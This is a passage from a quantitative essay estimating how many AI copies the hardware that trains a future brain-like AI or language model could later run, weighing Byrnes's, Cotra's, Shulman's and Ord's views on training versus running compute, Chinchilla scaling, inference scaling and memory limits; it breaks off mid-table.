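| One RTX 4090 gaming card (8.3e13 FLOP/s) | 0.8 | 0.08 | 24 years | 240 years |
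| One H100 (1e15 FLOP/s) | 10 | 1 | 2 years | 20 years |
| Ten H100s (1e16 FLOP/s) | 100 | 10 | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 100 H100s (1e17 FLOP/s) | 1,000 | 100 | 1 week | 10 weeks |

A fraction of a copy means one copy that runs slower than a person. The gaming card could run a copy at about 80% of human speed if r is 1e14, and at 8% if r is 1e15. In 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that this card could run an AI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a top gaming computer sold in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. He was picturing an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

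All the figures assume that the chips run at their rated speed. If they ran at 40% of that speed, the numbers of copies would fall to 40% of those shown, and the upbringings would take two and a half times as long.

The times for ten H100s are all longer than two weeks. In two weeks they can perform about 1.2e22 FLOP, while a 20-year upbringing takes 6e22 FLOP if r is 1e14 and 6e23 if r is 1e15. Byrnes's two-week schedule therefore requires an AI that learns with 5 to 50 times less computing than a child. He also forecasts training with 1,000 times less computing than GPT-4, which would be 3 to 30 times less than a child uses, so the two forecasts roughly agree.

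The gaming card fits Byrnes's figure of many months less well. At 8.3e13 FLOP/s, it would need more than four years to do what ten H100s do in two weeks. Lower-precision numbers make the card several times faster, which could cut the time to a year or two.

### Which savings leave more copies

Byrnes assumes that training will go at least 100 times faster than human learning. He expects the speedup to come from running each step faster than a brain can, learning in parallel and removing human inefficiencies. A speedup of 100 would shorten 20 years of learning to about ten weeks, and shortening it to two weeks would require a speedup of about 520.

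Faster steps and parallel learning both require hardware. Chips that can run one learner at 100 times human speed, or 100 learners side by side, can later run about 100 copies at human speed, with the exact number depending on how well the work divides. Removing inefficiencies requires no hardware, so if the AI can skip four fifths of a childhood, the builder needs only a fifth of the chips to meet the same deadline and can later run only a fifth as many copies.

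For two weeks of training on ten H100s, the speedup divides as follows:

| Quantity | r = 1e14 | r = 1e15 |
|---|---|---|
| Total speedup over a 20-year childhood | 520 | 520 |
| Speedup from hardware, which equals the number of copies | 100 | 10 |
| Speedup from needing less learning | 5 | 52 |
| Learning done, as time at human speed | 3.8 years | 4.6 months |

A fivefold saving is easy to believe, because children sleep, get bored and spend years on things an engineer doesn't need. It leaves the AI with about 34,000 hours of experience, as much as a child would get from nine hours a day for ten years. A fiftyfold saving leaves about 3,400 hours, less than two years of full-time work, to learn to see, speak and reason, and then learn engineering. Cutting out sleep and wasted time wouldn't be enough, so the AI would have to learn far more from each hour than a person does. The two-week schedule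 on ten chips is therefore reasonable with Byrnes's own figure for r, but hard to defend with Carlsmith's.

A builder who couldn't make these savings could buy more chips instead. Completing the full 20 years in two weeks would take 52 H100s if r is 1e14, or 520 if it is 1e15. At $34,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.8 million or $18 million. In both cases the hardware could run 520 copies.

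Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s per copy is an upper bound, and any lower value means more copies. At 1e13, ten H100s could run 1,000 copies and would get through a 20-year upbringing in about a week, even if the AI needed as much experience as a human. A small training run therefore doesn't by itself imply a small number of copies. Ten H100s can run only ten copies if each copy needs a whole chip, and an AI that demanding would also be the hardest to train in two weeks.

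The number is still tiny compared with forecasts for language models. Amodei expects millions of instances, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is at least 100,000 times what ten H100s could run, even at r = 1e14. But Byrnes expects the AI to run on more than ten chips eventually. He thinks the new approach could go from looking irrelevant to matching a million sped-up copies of John von Neumann within two years, and perhaps much faster.

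### If the first version is wasteful

The figure of 20 copy-years assumes that the AI is as good at learning as a brain, relative to the computing it needs to run, but early versions may not be. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects a transitional period in which such systems need perhaps 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts. Cotra had also multiplied the computing in a human lifetime by a range of values centred on 1,000, to allow for the inefficiency of artificial systems.

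The number of copies depends on whether only training is wasteful or running a copy is too. Suppose training takes 1,000 times as much computing as an upbringing, but a finished copy uses only as much computing as a brain. Training is then worth 20,000 copy-years, and a builder who finishes in two weeks has hardware for 520,000 copies, which is close to the range for language models. If running a copy is just as wasteful as training, training is worth only 20 copy-years and the builder has hardware for 520 copies, each needing 1,000 times as many chips as in the first case.

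One of Cotra's arguments implies a count in between. She cited comparisons of human technology with its natural counterparts, in which artefacts typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make and 10 to 1,000 times as much to operate. She likened training to making and running to operating. If AI followed this pattern, its efficiency disadvantage relative to humans would be about 100 times larger in training than in running. Training would then take enough computation to run one copy for about 2,000 years, rather than the 20 years of a human upbringing. If training took two weeks, the same hardware could run about 52,000 copies.

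Byrnes rejects the comparison in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. Estimates of the brain's computation in FLOP already describe what chips would have to do, so he thinks adding a penalty for using chips counts the same inefficiency twice. By his estimate, the 1e15 FLOP/s needed to simulate a brain would draw about 200 kilowatts, which is already a large penalty at ten thousand times the 20 watts a brain uses. He also argues that similar learning algorithms given similar data should produce similar results, so training and running should be equally efficient or inefficient.

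He goes further and expects artificial versions to need much less computing than a simulated brain. His example is a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a repeating rhythm. Simulating every neuron and connection takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer who understands the circuit can replace it with one line of code for a sine wave. Savings of this kind would reduce the computing needed for training and running by the same factor, so they wouldn't change the count of 20.

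The argument about double counting is convincing for chips, but it doesn't cover a learning algorithm that researchers have only half worked out, and Byrnes makes an exception for the earliest, thrown-together versions. Byrnes and the commenter disagree about how long that stage lasts. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI has a fairly simple core, and that going from the first impressive results to superhuman ability might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The commenter replies that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and that they still took many years of work. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

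In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes answered a similar objection by pointing out that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones. A start-up or university group that found a much better algorithm might therefore develop it on the machines it had, without first adapting it to a giant cluster. That is possible, but only if the algorithm becomes efficient before it attracts much investment. Otherwise the first working version could take as much hardware to train as a language model, and the number of copies that hardware could run would depend on whether running the algorithm was as inefficient as training it.

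### An AI that nobody has built

Brain-like AI doesn't exist, and nobody knows how to make it. Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that it is possible. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and a fairly small genome contains the instructions for building it. People invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, unmodified. But researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and none has led to a system of comparable ability. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that brain-like AI was 5 to 25 years away, and he stressed that he didn't really know.

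The small numbers in this section apply only if brain-like AI arrives before language models become general AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes flatly predicted that language models never will. His test for general AI is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He didn't argue for the prediction there, but expected events to settle it fairly soon.

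Byrnes gave some of his reasons in an interview with Liron Shapira (2026), host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He conceded that the abilities of language models would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to forecast them. He had also stopped saying that the models would plateau, because they can keep improving in some ways and still lack something essential, as chess programs do.

Byrnes thinks language models lack the ability to keep building new knowledge on their own earlier discoveries. Over thousands of years, people went from stone tools to a world economy with nobody to teach them. He believes that millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for as long with no new training data, would not. A language model can hold a new idea in the text it is working on, but its parameters don't change as it works, and he thinks the text can't hold a whole new science. For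 the same reason, he doubts that language models can become the country of geniuses that Amodei predicts.

Since then, language models have made major discoveries in mathematics. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials open since 1939. One mathematician told the magazine that people could check the result but still wanted a story to explain it. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic employees asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, and that Claude improved a related bound. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said the work showed that AI could do interesting research and not only solve problems people gave it. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the hypothesis itself.

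These results refute the idea that language models can only repeat what people already know, but they don't refute Byrnes's narrower claim. Proving even a very famous conjecture draws on a large body of existing mathematics, and it doesn't require a model to found a new field and keep learning from it for years. Still, this evidence wasn't available when Byrnes made his claim. If language models can find proofs that had eluded people for more than a century, he needs more than a thought experiment about a sealed world to support his confidence that they will never become general AI.

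Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why the brain's learning algorithm might still be undiscovered. He wrote that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and that the proof might still turn out to be simple. AI has now found a proof, which makes it more plausible that AI will find the learning algorithm too. In 2025, Byrnes doubted that language models would be more than useful research tools in that search. If he is wrong, the discovery may well come from a company that already runs language models on hundreds of thousands of chips and would not need to start with ten chips.

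## Why brains need so little training for their running cost

A human upbringing takes about 20 copy-years of computing, while training Llama 3 70B took about 140,000. A future AI's ratio of training to running compute depends on why the two differ. People may die too soon to train such large brains fully, brains may have a better way of learning, or evolution may have done most of the training in advance.

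To compare these explanations, it helps to split copy-years into two factors:

Y = E × k

E is the learner's total experience, measured in years at the pace of one copy. The other factor, k, is the computing needed to learn from an hour of experience, divided by the computing needed to run a copy for an hour. For a person, E is 20, and k is 1 because the brain learns while it works. For Llama 3 70B, E is about 47,500 and k is 3. An AI that needs less experience has a lower ratio only if k doesn't rise in proportion.

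### A large brain and a short life

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, gave the lifespan explanation in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. An animal that spends longer growing up is more likely to die before it reproduces, so the evolutionary disadvantage of a longer childhood grows exponentially. A company pays for a training run roughly in proportion to its length. Shulman concluded that animals get far less training than is ideal for brains of their size, and that a human-sized brain would ideally have "many millions of years of education."

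His figure comes from Chinchilla scaling, the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters to find the size that gave the lowest error at each compute budget. They then tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

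If each of a brain's roughly 1e14 synapses, the connections between neurons, counts as one parameter, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter requires 2e15 tokens. A person taking in 10 tokens per second would need about 6 million years to reach that total. Twenty years at that pace provides only 6.3 billion tokens, or 0.00006 per synapse. Even GPT-3 and Gopher, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as badly undertrained, had one or two tokens per parameter.

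A language model with 1e14 parameters and 2e15 training tokens would take 1.2e30 FLOP to train, and each copy would need 2e15 FLOP/s to run. The training compute would be enough for 19 million copy-years, about a million times the length of a human upbringing. Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copy-years assumed nearly the same training compute. A short lifespan could therefore explain most of the gap between his number and Byrnes's, if brains follow the same scaling law as language models.

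The rule itself holds up well, although a brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as Hoffmann's largest test model had parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that a formula in the original work implied 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. They traced the conflict to fitting software that had stopped too early, and corrected the formula:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / p^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

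L is the model's error in predicting text, p is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is constant, the second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model gets more data. For 1e14 parameters, the formula gives an optimum of about 13 tokens per parameter, or 4 million years of experience instead of 6 million. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the optimum changes so little with size because the two exponents are nearly equal.

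If Shulman is right, AI developers have no reason to copy the brain's ratio of training compute to running compute. The table shows two ways to use 3.8e24 FLOP, the compute a brain-sized language model would need to train on 20 years of experience.

| Quantity | Brain-sized model | Model with 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 trillion | 180 billion |
| Training tokens | 6.3 billion | 3.6 trillion |
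| Running compute per copy | 2e15 FLOP/s | 3.6e12 FLOP/s |
| Copy-years | 60 | 34,000 |
| Copies after two weeks of training | 1,600 | 880,000 |

The brain-sized model has 60 copy-years instead of 20 because language models have a k of 3. The smaller model would make better predictions, and the same hardware could run more than 500 times as many copies of it. But it would need about 11,000 years of experience at human pace. A builder could supply that much only from text, recordings or simulations, or by letting many instances pool what they learn.

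### Why size is not enough

Byrnes thinks the lifespan explanation is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He gave three reasons in a 2023 note added to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*.

One is that people's skills tend to level off, whereas a brain that had received a tiny fraction of its ideal training should keep improving for as long as the person practised. By the corrected formula, going from 20 to 40 years of experience would remove 22% of the error due to lack of data. Byrnes admits the evidence isn't clear-cut, because other changes with age could hide such gains.

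He also doubted that the brain has enough memory capacity. He had estimated that its 100 trillion synapses store at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. At 16 bits per parameter, that would fill a model with 6 billion parameters, which would ideally need about 400 years of experience instead of 6 million. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to about a trillion bits, which would increase the ideal amount of experience to 4,000 years.

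This reason is now weaker, because Byrnes also conceded in 2024 that he had confused the information a brain stores with the information it could store. He now thinks a good learner needs far more capacity than it ends up using, because it has to keep track of a huge number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false. Chinchilla scaling depends on the number of parameters, regardless of how much information they store, so we can infer little from a low estimate of stored knowledge about how much training the brain's size requires.

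His remaining reason is that the cortex probably learns so differently from a language model that Chinchilla scaling doesn't apply to it even approximately. The scaling formula supports him. Dwarkesh Patel points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so extra parameters can't make up for a large shortage of data. Patel calculates that an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. With the corrected constants, it would need closer to a seventh. Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would have needed at least 190 billion to do equally well, however many parameters it had.

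The formula also implies that a language model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses, trained on 20 years of human experience (6.3 billion tokens), would predict text about as well as a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens. That second model is only slightly larger than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The formula probably overstates how well the brain-sized model would do, because the five models in the original data with the fewest tokens per parameter had errors up to 70% higher than others with similar budgets, and even they had thousands of times more data per parameter than a brain.

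A short life can therefore explain why the brain is so large for the experience it gets, but not how people learn so much from so little. Shulman partly allowed for this by saying that brains are also more efficient than current models. His point about builders could still apply to brain-like AI. If a smaller network with the brain's learning algorithm could reach the same ability with more experience, a builder might well choose it and could then run more than 20 copies for each year of training. Nobody knows how much extra experience a given reduction in size would require.

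*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that brains are extremely oversized networks that learn in large, noisy steps. Such a network would perform poorly until late in training and memorise little, but its final solutions would work well in new situations. If brains learn this way, an AI builder would also need an oversized network and would inherit the brain's low ratio of training to running cost, at least during training. The training hardware could still run more copies afterwards if the builder managed to compress the finished network.

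### Learning more from each experience

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of its data. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to a million times as many.

Part of this difference comes from counting only words, because children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that a childhood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens when sensory data is included, which would still leave a gap of at least a hundredfold. He doubts that the extra data matters much, because people who are born blind or deaf miss much of it and are just as intelligent. His argument is convincing about sight, the source of most raw sensory data. It doesn't show that a child could do without all experience of the physical world, which nobody has tested.

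Comparisons of single skills are less fair, because a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps by altering a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. The average time to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The 20 copy-years of an upbringing include both this earlier learning and the driving lessons, so the number of copies doesn't depend on how the learning is split between them.

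Language models might close the gap through ordinary progress, but the record isn't encouraging. One well-known estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and found that together they accounted for less than a 10-fold gain (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

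In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes attributes most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as models grow. Researchers switched to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and after Chinchilla they corrected the balance between model size and training data. Byrnes guesses that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year.

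As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but cost $73 in computing to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better training text. The split is a rough guess, but its largest factor comes from choosing better data rather than learning more from the same data.

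Training Llama 3 70B took 7,000 times as many copy-years as a human upbringing. With improvements of 30% a year, closing that gap would take 34 years, even if every improvement went into needing less data. Meanwhile, companies are adding forms of training that teach even less per token, which increases the number of copy-years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that when a model learns by trial and error from long chains of reasoning, it gains less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens it writes.

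Slow progress may also reflect a lack of effort, since companies could usually get more text more cheaply than they could learn more from each page. Researchers who limit the data on purpose have done much better, especially with programs that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan or practise:

- EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. It beat the human score in 15 of 26 games but failed badly in some that reward long exploration. In Private Eye it scored about 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person.
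- Dreamer 4, published in 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training. It practised inside its own simulation and did better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.
- Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write new documents related to those they already had, then added these documents to the training text. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

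The two game-playing programs learned from amounts of experience comparable to a human's, but both used extra computation to get more out of it. EfficientZero V2 goes back over old games with its latest model, and Dreamer 4 generates imaginary ones. In the formula, these methods lower E and raise k. Suppose a general AI needed only 20 years of experience but used 100 times as much computing to learn from each hour as to run for an hour. Training would take 2,000 copy-years, so a builder who finished in two weeks could run about 52,000 copies on the same hardware, compared with 520 if learning from an hour took only as much computing as running for one.

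Some methods save both data and computing. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 160 million tokens of abstract patterns before any text, and it then learned language up to 1.6 times as fast. A gain of that size would hardly affect the number of copies.

People also replay memories and imagine events, but the brain does this with the same tissue and in the same 20 years, so the 20 copy-years already include that computation. The brain shows that learning with a low E and a k of 1 is possible, though no machine has yet learned this way to anything close to general ability. A builder who finds the brain's algorithm could get the same low ratio, while one who reaches human-level sample efficiency by adding simulation and replay to current methods would probably have hardware for many more copies.

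### Counting evolution as training

The comparison with an upbringing may also leave out most of the compute needed. Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a builder might have to repeat part of that search. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to speed up economic growth about tenfold, both with and without such a search. Two of its reference points give the lowest and highest estimates.

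For her lifetime anchor, she multiplied the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up by 1,000. She chose such a large factor mainly because AI models already needed far more experience than a person. By her count, GPT-3 had read for about 100 human lifetimes and the StarCraft program AlphaStar had played for 10,000. She also ruled out very small training runs, which brought her median to about 1e28 FLOP.

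Her evolution anchor is all the computation done by animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed about 1e16 seconds of evolution and an average of 1e21 animals alive at a time, most of them tiny. If each computed about as much as a nematode worm, at 1e4 FLOP/s, the total is 1e41 FLOP.

Between these extremes she placed a genome anchor, which assumes that an AI needs as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and several estimates for neural networks. The table converts some of her estimates into copy-years, using her central estimates for running compute of 1e15 FLOP/s for a brain and 1e16 FLOP/s for an AI.

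| Basis of the estimate | Training compute | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, before adjustment | 1e24 FLOP | about 32 |
| Lifetime anchor, after adjustment | 1e28 FLOP | about 32,000 |
| Neural network that gets quick feedback | 1e31 FLOP | about 32 million |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 FLOP | about 10 billion |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 FLOP | about 3e17 |

The last row is useful only as an extreme. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, would need almost two trillion years to perform 1e41 FLOP. Cotra thought it very likely that the amount of computation in her evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. She expected people to improve on natural selection in simple ways, such as using smaller populations and clearer measures of success.

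Cotra was even more sceptical of the lifetime anchor and, according to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, gave it a weight of only 5%. Her main objection was that computing on the scale of a human lifetime cost about $10 million in 2019, so if that were enough to train a transformative AI, some company should already have done it. Byrnes replied that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has discovered. Since then Meta has trained its largest Llama 3 model with 38 times the compute in Cotra's estimate of a lifetime, and the result was not a general AI. Current methods clearly need more than a lifetime's worth of compute, but Byrnes's claim is about a different method.

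Byrnes argues that evolution supplied a way to learn and very little knowledge. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex as a mostly uniform learning algorithm that starts with random settings. The genome has little room for more, since it holds about 750 megabytes, or 0.00006 bits for each synapse, while a leading language model takes up terabytes. Evolution also had little time to add specialised abilities after humans and chimpanzees split. Patel agrees that a genome is too small to contain a trained model. He thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from.

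Cotra notes that babies may still be born with useful expectations, for instance about faces, the structure of language and how objects behave. These could fit in a genome and save a learner a lot of time. AI developers would have to program them in or let the AI learn them, which would add some computing.

A harder problem is that the genome's small size doesn't show how much searching evolution did to find it. A six-digit code is short, but a thief may have to try a million combinations. The genome's size is good evidence that brains learn most of what they know within a lifetime, and therefore that training one AI with a known algorithm could take little compute, but it isn't evidence that finding the algorithm will take little compute.

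If the search requires many full-length training runs, its effect on the number of copies depends on how many runs the builder does at once. Suppose finding a good algorithm takes 1,000 runs of 20 copy-years each, or 20,000 copy-years. A builder with hardware for 520 copies could complete one run every two weeks and would need 38 years for all of them. Finishing within two years would take hardware for 10,000 copies, and doing all the runs in the same two weeks would take hardware for 520,000. So a search with many runs raises the number of copies only if the builder wants to finish it quickly and can afford the chips.

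Byrnes expects the search to need far fewer large runs. He thinks one or two at full length could be enough, along with many small experiments, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once after working out the settings on smaller models. He also expects researchers to do much of the search in public, by testing toy models and publishing the results, so whoever trains the first general AI won't have to pay for most of it. The GPT-3 example supports his estimate less than it seems to, because researchers by then had several years of experience with transformers and knew roughly how they improved with size. With a new algorithm, they would first have to find out whether small experiments predict anything about large ones.

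## What changes the computing needed for each copy

The number of training runs affects only the numerator of N = C / (r × T). The denominator can change just as much, because r depends on how long the model reasons about each task, how many copies share the same chips, and whether the copies keep learning as they work. Engineers can also reduce r long after training has ended.

### Longer reasoning

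In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Up to a point, longer chains produce better answers. Inference scaling means letting a trained model compute for longer on each task to get better answers.

Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that inference scaling reduces the number of copies. If a model reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much computing on each task, the chips can run only 1% as many copies as they could of an equally able model that didn't need the extra reasoning. The builder could instead keep all the copies and let each work 100 times more slowly, but the chips would still do only 1% as much work per day. Amodei expects copies to run at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave them at human speed or below.

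If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, the cluster that trained Llama 3 70B could run 47,000 copies instead of 4.7 million, and hardware that trained a brain-like AI in two weeks could run five instead of 520. But dividing the lowest estimates for language models by 100 would count reasoning twice, because those estimates use GPT-5's token counts on software tasks, which already include its reasoning.

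Ord's 1% also assumes that the larger, equally able model would need no more computing per token. An earlier version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests a rule of thumb that 100 times more running compute improves a model about as much as 25 times more training compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model with 25 times the training compute has five times the parameters, so each copy needs five times as much computing. On the same chips, the reasoning model could therefore run a twentieth as many copies as the larger model, not a hundredth. But if both models trained for the same length of time, the larger one needed 25 times as many chips. Its builder could use all of them to run 500 times as many copies as the reasoning model's builder could run on its own training chips.

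A builder can use more reasoning for some tasks than for others. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard mathematics problem and the usual amount on a simple one. If 1% of the work gets 1,000 times as much computing, the average computing per copy rises 11-fold and the number of copies falls to an eleventh.

If each new model needs more computing to do an hour's worth of human work, r will keep rising. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked for this trend in METR's tests. He divided the budget a model needed by the length of the tasks it could then complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising across models.

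The evidence is probably weaker than that. Ord notes that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1. His method also tends to overstate costs, because he divides the budget by the length of one task, while the same budget cap applies to every task and has to cover much longer ones.

### Trading training compute for running compute

Builders can also use more training compute so that each copy needs less compute to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists how far several methods can shift compute between the two while keeping performance the same. The table converts the paper's figures from powers of ten. Its last column compares the number of copies the training hardware can run at the two ends of each range, assuming the same training time.

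| Method | Range in training compute | Range in running compute | Difference in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 80-fold |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1,600-fold |
| Pruning (removing parameters that contribute little) | 10-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Many attempts, when answers are expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 280-fold |
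| Many attempts, when answers are cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 1,000,000,000-fold |

The number of copies differs so much because both changes move N in the same direction. A builder who trains with a tenth of the compute needs a tenth of the chips, and if each copy then takes ten times as much computing, those chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. In the last row, an extreme case, a model makes a million attempts at each answer and a program picks out a correct one.

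Epoch AI argues that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and running a model. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running. If it trains with ten times as much, it can run the model with a tenth as much, and the total falls from 101 units to 20 with no loss of quality. The best split shifts only slightly if the exchange isn't one for one. When a tenfold increase in training compute cuts running compute a hundredfold, two thirds of the total should go to training. At the exchange rates in the table, training should get between 37% and 67%.

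OpenAI's use of computing roughly fits this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that its models generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on 10 trillion tokens takes as much computing as generating 30 trillion. By 2025 OpenAI was producing far more tokens, but Epoch AI's estimate of its digital workers still assumed that 44% of its chips were running models for users. The rest included chips for experiments as well as final training runs, so this supports the pattern only loosely.

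A company that uses as much compute to run a model as to train it gets Y copy-years of work over the model's lifetime, where Y is the number of years the training compute could run one copy. For a brain-like AI trained for the length of a human upbringing, that would be only 20 copy-years. A builder who wanted more work than that would have a reason to train for longer, provided that the extra training reduced the compute needed to run each copy.

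Suppose the builder wants 520 copies to work for a year. Without any trade, training takes 20 copy-years of computing and running takes 520. If each doubling of the training computing halves the computing needed to run a copy, the plan that uses the least computing overall spends about five times as much on training and a fifth as much on running. Each then takes about 102 copy-years, measured by what an original copy uses. If training still took two weeks, the hardware could then run about 13,500 of the new copies. The low ratio of a human upbringing may therefore be a poor guide to what a builder would choose. However, nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm would allow this trade, and the tendency of human skills to level off suggests that more practice alone wouldn't be enough.

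Inference scaling strengthens the case for overtraining language models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies models that make several attempts at each task. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With ten attempts, a model that is right 10% of the time therefore finds a correct answer in 65% of cases. A smaller model is less likely to be right each time, but it can make more attempts with the same compute.

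Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The heavily overtrained models they then trained did better than models with the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the method counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. Total running compute was fixed, so the experiments show better answers at the same r, not a lower r. A builder could instead use the gain to make fewer attempts and run more copies.

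Data on much larger models suggest that reasoning can't fully replace training. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared benchmark scores by training compute and by the number of tokens used. The work was part of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. At every token budget, the best models with more training compute scored higher than the best models with less. Scores also levelled off as models used more tokens, in every half-year studied.

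To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 1e24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 powers of ten, or 25-fold, but the token counts imply 14-fold. The difference in running compute is probably smaller still, because a smaller model takes less compute to generate each token. If the models followed Chinchilla scaling, the smaller ones would have about a third as many parameters as the larger ones and would need 4.5 times as much running compute for the same score.

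Newer models tend to have both more training compute and better algorithms, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b avoid this problem because they were released on the same day. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token and the smaller model uses 3.6 billion, so it takes only about 1.4 times as much computing to run. If both models had been trained in the same amount of time, the larger model's training hardware could run about six times as many copies of it as the smaller model's hardware could run of the smaller model, and each copy would be more capable.

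A developer with money to spend on both training and reasoning is therefore unlikely to increase reasoning a hundredfold without also increasing training. Ord's 1% is most relevant if companies run out of ways to improve models through training.

### Memory and sharing

Most of the estimates so far count only arithmetic, but memory sets a second limit, and the number of copies is the lower of the two. The copies share one set of parameters, while each needs private memory for its own text. For every token, the model stores intermediate results that it will need when it produces later tokens, and engineers call this store the KV cache. If M is the total memory, W the memory for the parameters and m the private memory per copy, then

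copies that fit = (M − W) / m

A server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB of memory. Llama 3 70B's parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, and all copies on the server can share them. If each copy needs another 5 GB of its own, the server can hold (640 − 140) / 5 = 100 copies. If every copy also had its own parameters, each would need 145 GB and only four would fit.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reports that this model needs 327,680 bytes of private memory for each token, so 5 GB holds about 15,000 tokens. A copy producing 10 tokens per second would fill it in 25 minutes. The table shows what happens when copies have to keep more text in view. The last column shows the most that copies with shared parameters could produce in total, given how fast the chips can read their memory.

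| Text held by each copy | Private memory | Copies, shared parameters | Copies, own parameters | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
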